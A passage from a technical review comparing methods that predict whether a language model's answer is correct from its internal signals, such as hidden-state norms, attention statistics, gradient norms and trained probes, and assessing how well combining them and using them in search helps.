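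Their theorem links these features to the norm. If a hidden state is the sum of a base part and a perpendicular reasoning part, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert h \rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h_{\text{reasoning}} \rVert^2$$

If the base part of a hidden state has length 3 and a perpendicular reasoning part has length 4, the hidden state has length 5. The total activity of the reasoning features therefore grows roughly with the square root of the increase in the squared norm. This holds if the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state accurately, its features are nearly perpendicular, and the reasoning features are separate from the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that these conditions were approximately satisfied. But any other perpendicular part also lengthens the vector, so a large norm may not come from reasoning.

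In four models, the hidden-state norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activity of the reasoning features across layers. Some of that agreement is expected, because both quantities rise toward the last layers. The norm in the last quarter of the layers also had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the entropy of the next-token distribution, so it partly duplicates information already available from the output.

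An intervention gives stronger evidence that long hidden states matter. Zhang and colleagues shrank the hidden states of 1 percent of tokens to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of Qwen3-14B's layers. Accuracy on AIME fell from 66 to 30 percent when they chose the tokens with the longest hidden states, and to 43 percent when they chose tokens at random. On GSM8K, it fell from 96 percent to 86 and 90 percent, respectively. However, the two interventions were not equally strong, because shrinking a long vector to a tenth of its length removes more than shrinking a short one by the same factor.

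None of this connects the norm to correct answers. To choose between several answers, Zhang and colleagues add up the norms over all the tokens and the upper two-thirds of the layers, and pick the answer with the highest total:

$$S = \sum_{t}\ \sum_{l=L/3}^{L} \lVert h_{l,t} \rVert$$

Choosing the answer with the highest summed norm beat choosing the one with the highest mean log-probability. But the sum grows with length, so a 1,000-token answer scores twice as high as a 500-token answer with the same average norm. The score therefore favors long answers, while the token-to-token signals tend to favor short ones. Comparing the score with a rule that picks the longest answer would show how much the norm adds. Zhang and colleagues caution that they measure "internal deliberation intensity rather than absolute factual correctness".

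### The rank of a correlation matrix

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Large Language Models' Reasoning Paths via Correlation Matrix Rank*, compare the hidden states of the solution with those of the problem. If the solution's tokens have hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_M$ and the problem's have $n_1, \dots, n_N$, all taken from layer 26, the correlation matrix has the entries

$$R_{ij} = h_i \cdot n_j$$

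so each row describes how one solution token relates to every word of the problem. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns among its rows. A matrix with the rows (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3) has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of the first. Changing the last row to (0, 3) makes the rank 2. In practice almost every row differs slightly from the others, so Liu and colleagues count only the singular values above a threshold $\delta$ and divide by the number of tokens in the solution. They repeat the calculation with the solution placed before the problem and add the two results. A lower score counts in the solution's favor.

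They argue that a correct solution uses a few key patterns in the problem, while a wrong one adds irrelevant material that brings in new patterns. They prove this for a model with a single simplified attention layer, but they assume that the wrong steps contain noise or information unrelated to the problem. Many errors contain neither. For example, the stray 3 in trace B of the sodas problem comes from the problem itself, so it need not raise the rank.

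The main experiment directly tested whether the score could rank attempts at one question, using pairs of solutions to the same MATH problem, one correct and one incorrect. The correct solution had the lower score in 72.4 percent of pairs for LLaMA2-13B and 78.3 percent for LLaMA3-70B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Length contributed to the accuracy here too. When Liu and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, LLaMA2's accuracy was still above 65 percent with thresholds of up to 1, but higher thresholds could reverse the result.

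The best figure, 79.2 percent, came from solutions written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose internals are not accessible. Liu and colleagues fed the text to LLaMA2-13B and used that model's hidden states, so the method can be used with closed models. But the score here measures a property of the written solution as LLaMA2-13B processes it, and cannot depend on anything GPT-3.5-Turbo computed and left out of its text.

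The Self-Indicator method uses the score to weight a vote among solutions. With five solutions, the one with the lowest score counts three times as much as the one with the highest. On MATH, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 48.2 percent with one attempt, 55.2 percent with a majority vote and 56.9 percent with Self-Indicator. The paper's headline gain of more than 8 percent is measured against a single attempt. Over majority voting, the gain for the three models was 1.7 to 2.1 points on MATH and 0.1 to 0.9 points on GSM8K.

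### A stronger reading of the output

Any claim that hidden states reveal more than the output depends on how well the output has been read. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make such a claim for multiple-choice questions in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They took 50 questions with known answers and gave a model each question with one option at a time. For each question, they took the hidden states about two-thirds of the way up the network and subtracted the average for the wrong options from the hidden state for the right one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, and an option scores highly if its hidden state points that way.

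The tests covered five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-2B chose correctly 44.4 percent of the time by log-probability and 66.5 percent by direction. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.7 percent by log-probability and 80.4 percent by direction. In a detection test using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1,999 pairs of ARC questions and options, the direction separated right from wrong options with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

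The log-probabilities came from what *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze scoring. The model receives each option without the others, and the option's score is the probability of its wording. A correct option with an unusual wording can score lower than a wrong one with a common wording. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options as A, B, C and so on, and each option's score is the probability of its letter.

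Armstrong and colleagues measured all these gains, including the one in AUROC, against cloze scoring. The gains therefore don't show that the direction would beat lettered scoring, which lets the model compare the options.

The largest gains, about 38 to 52 points, were on TruthfulQA. Hidden states could plausibly help there because models tend to assign high probability to popular misconceptions. The direction may also have learned from its 50 examples how true answers in that set tend to sound. Directions learned on one kind of test didn't work well on another. Those for ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA were close to perpendicular in most models, and using the ARC direction to choose sentence endings reduced accuracy by 11 to 27 points. The ARC direction also failed to rank a model's own answers. When a model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, picking by direction gave 35.3 percent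 accuracy, compared with 36.0 percent for its default answer and 46.7 percent for choosing a correct answer whenever there was one.

These experiments give a reason to check how the studies of Chain-of-Embedding and the token-to-token signals measured output confidence, although they didn't test those signals themselves. Vilas and colleagues ended each trace with the words "Final Answer:" and measured the entropy of the next token. A long trace has usually reached an answer by that point, so the model only has to copy it. The AUROC was 0.44, worse than guessing, although Ghasemabadi and Niu got 0.79 from entropy on competition mathematics with a smaller model. A software mistake can also produce an AUROC below 0.5. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that a widely available library computes P(True) from the word "True" where Qwen3 models write a different token, such as a letter. For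 Qwen3-4B, that gave AUROCs of 0.42 on MMLU and 0.19 on TriviaQA.

Hidden states add a little information to a good output-based score. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to a combined output-based score raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. On a test of whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, because the output-based score was already close to perfect.

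*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why the gains are small. The model determines whether it refuses a question or invents an answer, so its hidden states must contain that information, but they may not represent whether the answer is correct, since that depends on how the answer compares with the world. In that study, a hidden-state probe predicted correctness only 2.4 points better than features of the prompt did, which was within the noise, and it did 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects.

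The advantage can be larger when the hidden states contain relevant information that the model's text conveys poorly. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) estimated economic statistics from hidden states. A linear model fitted to a few dozen labeled examples was often more accurate than the language model's written estimate, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering.

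## What combining the signals adds

Combining scores helps when they make different mistakes. In published comparisons, a combination has usually beaten its best single score by about three AUROC points or less, and combination weights that work on one kind of question often fail on another. Adding hidden states to a thorough output-based score improved error detection only slightly, and other signals could overlap with output-based scores in the same way.

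### From sums to trained networks

The simplest method is to add the scores. Raw scores are on different scales, so the usual first step is to standardize each score $s$ with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Without this step, the score with the largest values largely determines the combined result. Token probabilities in the soda example range from 0.78 to 0.95, and gradient norms in the VIGOR experiment ranged from 90 to 180, so adding two such scores without rescaling them would give almost the same number as the gradient norm alone.

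In the soda example, mean token probability is highest for trace B, which is incorrect. Suppose an attention score is 0.35, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20 for traces A to E. It is highest for trace D, which is also incorrect. If we standardize both scores across the five traces and add them, the sums are 1.54 for A, 0.75 for B, −0.25 for C, 0.55 for D and −2.59 for E. The sum is highest for A, the correct trace, because both scores are fairly high for A and each is highest for a different incorrect trace.

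Adding requires no labels, but the designer has to know the right sign for every score. Signs are not stable, as the reversed CoE-R scores and gradient norms showed. A classifier can learn the signs and weights from labeled answers. Logistic regression, the most common choice, estimates

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - \sum_k w_k z_k\big)}$$

with one weight $w_k$ for each score and a constant $b$. For example, *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) fits such a model to the mean and maximum of both attention entropy and output entropy, along with a few related features. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), a detector for models that process images and text, trains a separate logistic regression on the output of every attention head and on every layer's hidden state, and then pools their predictions. A model the size of Qwen3-8B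 would need 1,188 of them.

The most flexible method trains a small neural network directly on the attention maps and hidden states, so the designer doesn't have to choose how to summarize them. This method also needs the most labeled answers.

### How much a second score can add

A simple model shows when a second score is worth having. Assume that a score is normally distributed among correct answers and among incorrect ones, with the same variance, and that the two averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

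$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to $d = 0.74$. If $K$ equally good scores all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their sum has a separation of

$$d_K = d\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}$$

This gives the following AUROCs for scores that each reach 0.70 alone:

| Correlation | Two scores | Ten scores |
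|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Ten scores that correlate with each other at 0.8 are hardly better than one. The relevant correlation is measured separately among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones. Across all answers, any two useful scores are correlated simply because both predict correctness.

Internal signals are probably correlated within each class, because many of them partly measure output confidence. Examples are the output layer's gradient norm, the length of the hidden state and how far back attention reaches. Answer length and question difficulty also affect many signals at once. None of the studies covered so far reports within-class correlations between the main signals, so the formula can't predict the gain from combining a particular pair.

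When scores differ in quality, one that is nearly useless alone can still be valuable in a trained combination if it correlates strongly with the better one. Suppose one score has an AUROC of 0.70 and the other 0.55. If they are independent, adding them with equal weight lowers the AUROC to 0.68, and the best weights raise it only to 0.705. If their correlation is 0.8, the best weights reach 0.76, because the weak score then mostly measures something that distorts the better one, such as length, and the classifier can subtract it. The gain carries over to new questions only if the correlation is the same for them.

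### Gradient norms with output confidence

Grünefeld and colleagues tested such a pair by fitting a logistic regression to the squared gradient norm and $p(1-p)$ together. On TruthfulQA, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Model | $p(1-p)$ | Squared gradient norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
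| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The average gain over $p(1-p)$ was 0.027, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.054 (p = 0.018). It came entirely from OLMo and Phi-4, while the two Llama models did slightly worse with both scores than with $p(1-p)$ alone. On TriviaQA, the gain was 0.006 and not statistically significant, and the combination scored 0.61, well below P(True)'s 0.69.

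For OLMo and Phi-4, the gains are larger than two independent scores would produce. The normal model predicts 0.53 and 0.66, but the observed values are 0.57 and 0.69. This may be because the squared gradient norm contains output confidence as a factor. With $p(1-p)$ as a second input, the classifier could partly cancel that factor and make better use of the deeper layers' contribution. But these two models had the smallest TruthfulQA sets, with about 500 answers each, so chance could explain a difference of 0.03 or 0.04.

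Like the gradient norm alone, the two-score classifier did not generalize to models it had not been trained on. Its average AUROC on these models was 0.48 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for TriviaQA. On Llama 3.2, it was 0.33 and 0.35, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones.

### Longer lists of features

The largest matched comparison covers 19 sets of features. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained linear probes on all of them for five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven question sets, most of which call for short factual answers. The table shows average AUROCs for probes tested on the same question set they were trained on. It also shows results for Qwen3-8B when the probe came from a different type of task, such as multiple choice instead of open questions:

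| Features | Same question set | Different type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| The same attention weights and mean token probability | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy and two measures of variation between layers | 0.76 | 0.75 |

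Adding mean token probability to the attention weights improved the AUROC by less than one point. For Qwen3-8B, this added one number to a list of 2,304. On a different type of task, the combined probe did no better than token probability alone, so the attention weights added nothing there. The table also supports the earlier point about reading the output properly, since a probe on the ten highest probabilities at each step, averaged over the answer, did far better than one on the highest probability alone, and it used no internal signal.

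The last row is the most surprising. Its three inputs are single numbers with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.53 and 0.52 on their own. Together they reached 0.76, and the AUROC barely fell on a different type of task. If the inputs were independent and worked in the same direction everywhere, the normal model would predict only about 0.59. Srey and colleagues found that the two layer measures did not have a stable direction. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes produced nearly reversed rankings for the same questions. This instability lowers the averages for the single scores, and a classifier with all three inputs may be able to use one to correct another. The layer-to-layer scores from Chain-of-Embedding, which are also single numbers, reached only 0.55 and 0.53 in this comparison.

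Using small neural networks instead of linear probes improved the results for weak features but made little difference for hidden states or attention weights, and the networks generally transferred worse. Between 128 and 256 labeled examples were enough to reach most of the achievable accuracy.

*CrossHallu* tests a mixed list of features across languages. Its hidden-state features measure how much the hidden state changes between every second layer, and its attention features do the same for attention weights. The rest describe the highest and lowest token probabilities at each step. One of these has the name "mean probability gradient", but it has nothing to do with derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. It is the average jump in the top token's probability from one step to the next:

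$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big|\,p^{\max}_{t+1} - p^{\max}_t\,\big|$$

The feature measures how unsteady the output confidence is by averaging the jumps between successive top probabilities. If the top probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the jumps are 0.4 and 0.3, and the feature is 0.35.

A small network takes all the features as input. The experimenters trained and tested it on English TruthfulQA, an Arabic translation of the same questions, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions that includes topics such as religion and Arab culture. Averaged over the six models in the study, the AUROCs are:

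| Trained on | English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Changing the language lowered the detector's score more than changing the subject matter. The score fell by 0.12 to 0.14 when the detector moved between the English and Arabic versions of TruthfulQA, even though the questions have the same meaning. Within Arabic, a detector trained on the translated questions worked slightly better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. Results varied widely by model. Phi-4-mini lost nothing from English to Arabic, while Silma, a model optimized for Arabic, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The experimenters also improved the transfer between languages by rescaling the test features using the whole test set, which someone checking one answer at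 a time could not do.

Combining the features gave a modest but fairly dependable gain. On English TruthfulQA, hidden-state features alone averaged 0.69, attention features 0.69 and probability features 0.64, compared with 0.72 for all three together. On the Arabic version, the figures were 0.71, 0.65, 0.64 and 0.75. The exception was the Arabic-English model ALLaM, for which hidden states alone scored higher than the full set in English (0.71 against 0.70) and probabilities alone scored higher in Arabic (0.66 against 0.65). But the best single group varied from model to model, and someone without labeled answers would not know which one to choose.

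Attention seems to add more when the question comes with a source text. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models read a passage, a question and another model's finished answer, and trained probes to detect answers that the passage doesn't support. They measured F1, which is high only if the probe flags most of the unsupported answers and few of the supported ones. With a 4-billion-parameter reader, adding attention-sink scores to hidden states raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.78 on HaluBench and from 0.63 to 0.67 on TRIVIA+, but left it unchanged at 0.57 on RAGTruth. Across the three tests and four reader sizes, adding attention features to other signals gave a statistically significant improvement in 6 of the 12 cases and never a significant loss.

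Those gains may come partly from an uneven comparison. The hidden-state features came from one middle layer, while the sink scores came from every head in every layer, and both were compressed to 64 numbers. Hidden states from several layers might have supplied some of the same information as the sink scores. The group also found that a simple word-count classifier, given only the answers, reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the original version of HaluBench. They filtered the data for that reason, but the result shows that a detector can score well on such a benchmark without checking any evidence.

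### Gnosis, a network for whole traces

Gnosis, a network with about 5 million parameters built by Ghasemabadi and Niu, combines attention and hidden states the most thoroughly. The language model itself stays fixed. Gnosis processes a finished answer and its prompt in four steps.

1. **Compression.** Gnosis takes the last layer's hidden states and reduces the sequence to 192 positions, whatever its original length. It shrinks each attention map to a grid of 256 by 256 cells. For a text of 12,000 tokens, one cell averages the attention between two blocks of about 47 tokens, so the grid shows the general layout of attention but not single words.
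2. **Hidden-state encoder.** Filters of several widths slide along the 192 positions and pick up local changes. A small attention network then relates all the positions to one another and condenses them into one vector.
3. **Attention encoder.** A small image-recognition network processes each map as if it were a picture. A second set of features comes from fixed formulas for the map's entropy, its texture, how much weight lies near the diagonal, and where the weight is centered. Gnosis arranges the results by layer and head, mixes information between neighbors in this arrangement, and condenses everything into a second vector.
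4. **Fusion.** A final small network takes both vectors and produces the probability that the answer is correct. It can rely more on one vector for some answers and more on the other for others.

For training, Ghasemabadi and Niu had each language model answer about 14,000 competition mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. They labeled each answer automatically by comparing it with the reference answer. For the largest model, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b, this took 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

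They compared Gnosis with token entropy, a probe on the final answer token's hidden state, and two reward models from the Skywork series with 8 billion parameters each. These are the AUROCs for answers from Qwen3-1.7B:

| Score | Competition mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork reward model, Llama version | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
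| Skywork reward model, Qwen3 version | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The result on mathematics is among the best for any method that uses internal signals. Gnosis had an advantage because it was trained on the same kinds of mathematics and trivia questions as the test, with answers from the same model. It was not trained on MMLU-Pro, where it led the better reward model by 0.04. The test excluded outputs without a valid final answer, so detecting cut-off traces could not improve Gnosis's score.

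Ghasemabadi and Niu also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge that reads the question and the answer. The comparison depends on which model wrote the answers:

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gnosis | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Gemini | gpt-oss-20b, Gnosis | gpt-oss-20b, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

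Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than Gnosis at judging gpt-oss-20b's mathematics and academic answers, and also Qwen3-1.7B's trivia answers (0.90 against 0.87), although the abstract states that Gnosis "consistently outperforms" large external judges. On mathematics, Gemini did better with gpt-oss-20b's answers than with the Qwen model's, while Gnosis did worse, so Gnosis's difficulty does not seem to come from the written solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than a year old, and current models would probably be stronger judges.

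To find out what each part contributes, Ghasemabadi and Niu trained versions with only one of the two encoders on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Input | Competition mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention maps only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

On mathematics, hidden states and attention maps each score 0.92, and combining them raises the score to 0.95. Under the normal model, the combination would reach 0.98 if the two were independent, and 0.95 implies a correlation of about 0.46, so they overlap considerably but not completely. Combining them gains nothing over hidden states alone on TriviaQA, or over attention maps alone on MMLU-Pro. These results fit Ghasemabadi and Niu's conclusion that attention is most useful for long reasoning, but they come from one model, which is limited evidence for it.

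However, the hidden-state encoder uses only the last layer, while the attention encoder uses every fifth layer. Restricting the attention encoder to the first and last layers lowered its AUROC on mathematics from 0.92 to 0.64. The gain from attention maps could therefore come from the middle layers, and hidden states from those layers might provide it too.

Text length is another possible explanation, because the maps still reflect it after they are all shrunk to the same size. A head that attends mostly to nearby tokens produces a bright band along the diagonal of its map, and the band in the shrunken map is thinner for longer texts. Ghasemabadi and Niu didn't test how well the number of tokens alone predicts correctness, so it is unclear how much of the 0.95 comes from length.

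Much of Gnosis's performance comes from how it processes the sequence of hidden states. A plain network on the averaged hidden states reached 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.92 for the full hidden-state encoder. This differs from Srey and colleagues' finding that linear probes are hard to beat, probably because the answers in their study were mostly a few words long. The choice of attention features mattered less. The fixed formulas matched the image network on mathematics, at 0.92, but scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on the other two tests.

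Gnosis also transferred better than the gradient scores, at least within one family of models. The version trained on Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.93 on mathematics answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on Qwen3-4B-Thinking itself. Transfer was weaker between models that write long reasoning traces and models that answer directly.

### Attention and gradients in one verifier

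A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no verifier that uses both attention weights and parameter gradient norms while a model generates, though one may exist. The closest match is *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026), which runs a finished solution forward and backward through the model. For each component of the model, it records two measures of activation size and a third that multiplies activation size by gradient norm, but not attention weights. Kamat and colleagues' Grad Detect trains a network on gradients from every layer, but it doesn't use attention weights either.

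One obstacle is that the software that runs large models doesn't keep the attention weights. For a layer with 32 heads, they take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. A widely used method called FlashAttention avoids storing them by processing the text in blocks, keeping only running totals and discarding the weights. *CrossHallu* had to use slower standard code to get the weights.

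Volodichev and colleagues showed that many detectors don't need the stored weights. HeadEntropy's measure of spread, $1 - \sum_j a_j^2$, is an example. If $x_j$ is the raw score for position $j$, the code can keep two running totals:

$$\ell = \sum_j e^{x_j}, \qquad A = \sum_j e^{2x_j}, \qquad 1 - \sum_j a_j^2 = 1 - \frac{A}{\ell^2}$$

Suppose the exponentials are 2 and 1 in one block and 4 and 1 in the next. After the first block, their sum is 3 and the sum of their squares is 5. After the second, these totals are 8 and 22, so the spread is 1 − 22/8² ≈ 0.66. This method never has to hold all four weights at once. The real code also rescales the totals so they don't get too large.

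Entropy and the share of attention on the prompt work the same way. LLM-Check's attention score needs one weight per token, which the code can look up afterwards. Sink scores take more computation because they add up the attention that one token receives from many later ones. Each later token has its own total $\ell$, known only at the end, so the code has to compute all the scores a second time. Gnosis needs whole attention maps, for which Volodichev and colleagues offer no fast method.

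The researchers' code computes the statistics for five published detectors in every layer of Qwen3-8B. This added 16 percent to the time of a forward pass at 2,000 tokens and 1.4 percent at 35,000. The code works only on finished answers. Computing the statistics token by token during generation would require new code, which the researchers think is possible but haven't written. The current code also doesn't support layers that attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, which rules out most layers of models like OLMo3.

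Gradients are the larger obstacle because each candidate needs its own backward pass. An ordinary backward pass over a batch adds the candidates' gradients together, which loses their separate norms. A search that compares eight candidates at each of 30 steps would need 240 backward passes. At a tenth of a second each, typical of Grünefeld and colleagues' timings for short answers, one question would take 24 seconds, and longer texts would take more. Storing a full gradient for Qwen3-8B also takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, as much as the model itself. The code can avoid this by adding up the squares layer by layer and discarding each layer's gradient afterward.

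The reported costs come from different hardware and text lengths, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Check | Extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | None | None |
| Attention spread, prompt share and single weights | Running totals and a few lookups | 1 to 30 percent of an attention layer's time |
| The same, with sink scores | Second pass over the attention scores | 16 to 87 percent of an attention layer's time |
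| Gnosis | Small network | 25 milliseconds, apparently without the work of obtaining the maps |
| Gradient norm | One backward pass per answer | 0.06 to 0.15 seconds for a short answer |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | Forward pass through a second model | 0.9 seconds for up to 12,000 tokens, 2.5 seconds for up to 24,000 |
| Five or ten more samples | Generating new answers | 3 to 11 seconds for short answers |

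A study of finished answers would avoid most of these problems. FlashAttention's backward pass recomputes the attention scores, so a program that already needs the gradient could probably collect attention statistics with little extra computation. Comparing the two signals on a few thousand labeled answers would give their correlation within each class, and from that a first estimate of how much a verifier could gain by using both. The signals may overlap heavily, because the spread of a head's attention partly determines how strongly its weights respond to training, and the gradient norm includes that response.

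## Choosing between generation paths with internal signals

A verifier can choose among finished answers, choose the next step of an unfinished answer, or stop an attempt that seems to be failing. All three uses require comparing attempts at the same question, but most of the AUROCs reported so far were calculated across answers to different questions. In the comparisons that used equal numbers of samples, verifiers that used internal signals beat majority voting by about 2 to 5 percentage points, and output confidence alone achieved part of that gain.

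### Searching one step at a time

Choosing among finished answers means best-of-N selection or a weighted vote. Choosing steps requires a search, in which a step may be a line, a sentence or a paragraph. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026), in *ReProbe*, describe the usual loop, called beam search. It keeps $B$ unfinished traces at a time:

1. For each of the $B$ traces, sample $N$ candidates for the next step. This gives $BN$ longer traces.
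2. Score each longer trace with the verifier.
3. Keep the $B$ traces with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the traces are finished, and return the one with the highest score.

With $B = 1$, the search is greedy and follows a single trace. In the sodas problem, the candidates for one step might be "9 + 8 + 5 = 22" and "9 + 8 + 5 + 3 = 25". If the verifier ranks the first candidate higher, the search discards the mistaken second one before it can make the later text predictable.

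The search cannot return to a trace it has discarded. If each step has a 98 percent chance of keeping at least one trace that leads to the right answer, the chance that one remains after 30 steps is about 55 percent. The search also takes a lot of compute. With $B = N = 5$, the model writes 25 candidates for every step, about as much text as 25 complete attempts.

Stopping works in a similar way but adds no new branches. The model starts many traces, drops those with low scores and finishes the others. This requires a score that works on unfinished text, such as the one from Gnosis.

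### Good detection without good selection

Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A score gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy question and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one. Pairing each of the ten correct attempts with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. The correct attempt has the higher score in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the incorrect one has the higher score in one. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. But attempts at the same question all have the same score, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5 and best-of-ten selection is a random draw.

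He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, measured how much of a real probe's performance comes from this effect. They sampled 32 traces per question from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden states 15 percent of the way through a trace to predict whether the final answer would be correct. These are the average AUROCs:

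| Test set | Across questions | Within one question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Almost all of the probe's ability came from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. In a second test, He and colleagues cut traces short, added the words "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. When they cut a trace near its start, almost none of the completions were correct, but a small network could already predict from the hidden states whether the full trace would succeed.

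Hidden states may still carry information about individual attempts, despite the low scores within questions. At 15 percent, many traces that later fail have not gone wrong yet, so there may be no difference to detect. Few of the signals covered earlier have been tested directly on attempts at the same question. Exceptions include VIGOR's gradient norm, Self-Indicator's matrix rank and the hidden-state trajectories that Vilas and colleagues used to pick between five traces.

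### Training on pairs from the same question

He and colleagues' own method, PAIR, compares a successful and a failed trace of the same question at a similar point in the reasoning. Step 2 may be setup in one trace and the main calculation in another, so they convert step numbers into phases. Step $j$ of a trace with $L$ steps belongs to phase

$$b = 1 + \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{L-1}\right)$$

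where $K$ is the most common number of steps in the training traces. With $K = 5$, the steps of a three-step trace belong to phases 1, 3 and 5.

For each phase, they train a linear score $s_b$ on pairs of hidden states, $h^+$ from a successful trace and $h^-$ from a failed one, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_b(h^+) - s_b(h^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Anything that adds the same vector to both hidden states, such as the difficulty of the question, cancels in the difference. The score can therefore only learn from what distinguishes the two attempts.

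The last phase separated good traces from bad ones best, so He and colleagues used it to choose among 32 traces. The table gives the average AUROC within questions and the accuracy of the chosen trace:

| Probe | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, last phase | 0.76, 88% | 0.82, 73% | 0.82, 96% |
| Ordinary probe just before the answer | 0.61, 79% | 0.77, 71% | 0.77, 93% |
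| Ordinary probe at 25 percent of the trace | 0.59, 84% | 0.57, 61% | 0.56, 86% |

PAIR leads on all three test sets. But it was trained on up to 32 traces per question, while the ordinary probes were trained on only one, so some of the lead may come from extra training data. Even AUROC within a question is an imperfect guide to selection, because best-of-N uses only the top score. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, PAIR had an AUROC of 0.91 and an ordinary probe at 80 percent of the trace had 0.68, yet both chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time.

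The comparison also leaves out majority voting. PAIR's best-of-32 accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 was 46.6 percent. Majority voting reached 63.4 percent in Kang and colleagues' test of the same model. That test used more attempts and different prompts, so the gap is only weak evidence that majority voting would do better.

To test whether the directions affect the reasoning, He and colleagues used them to steer Llama, but only when a hidden state scored below most successful training traces. The percentages they report fit tests of 150, 150 and 75 questions, which gives these counts:

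| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 84.6% | 12 | 4 |
| MATH-500 | 42.0% | 47.3% | 11 | 3 |
| Logic puzzles | 74.6% | 76.0% | 11 | 10 |

The two mathematics results together are unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005 on a sign test), so the directions probably influence the outcome. On the logic puzzles, steering changed many answers, but almost as many for the worse as for the better. Steering in a random direction with the same strength would show how many of these changes any disturbance would cause.

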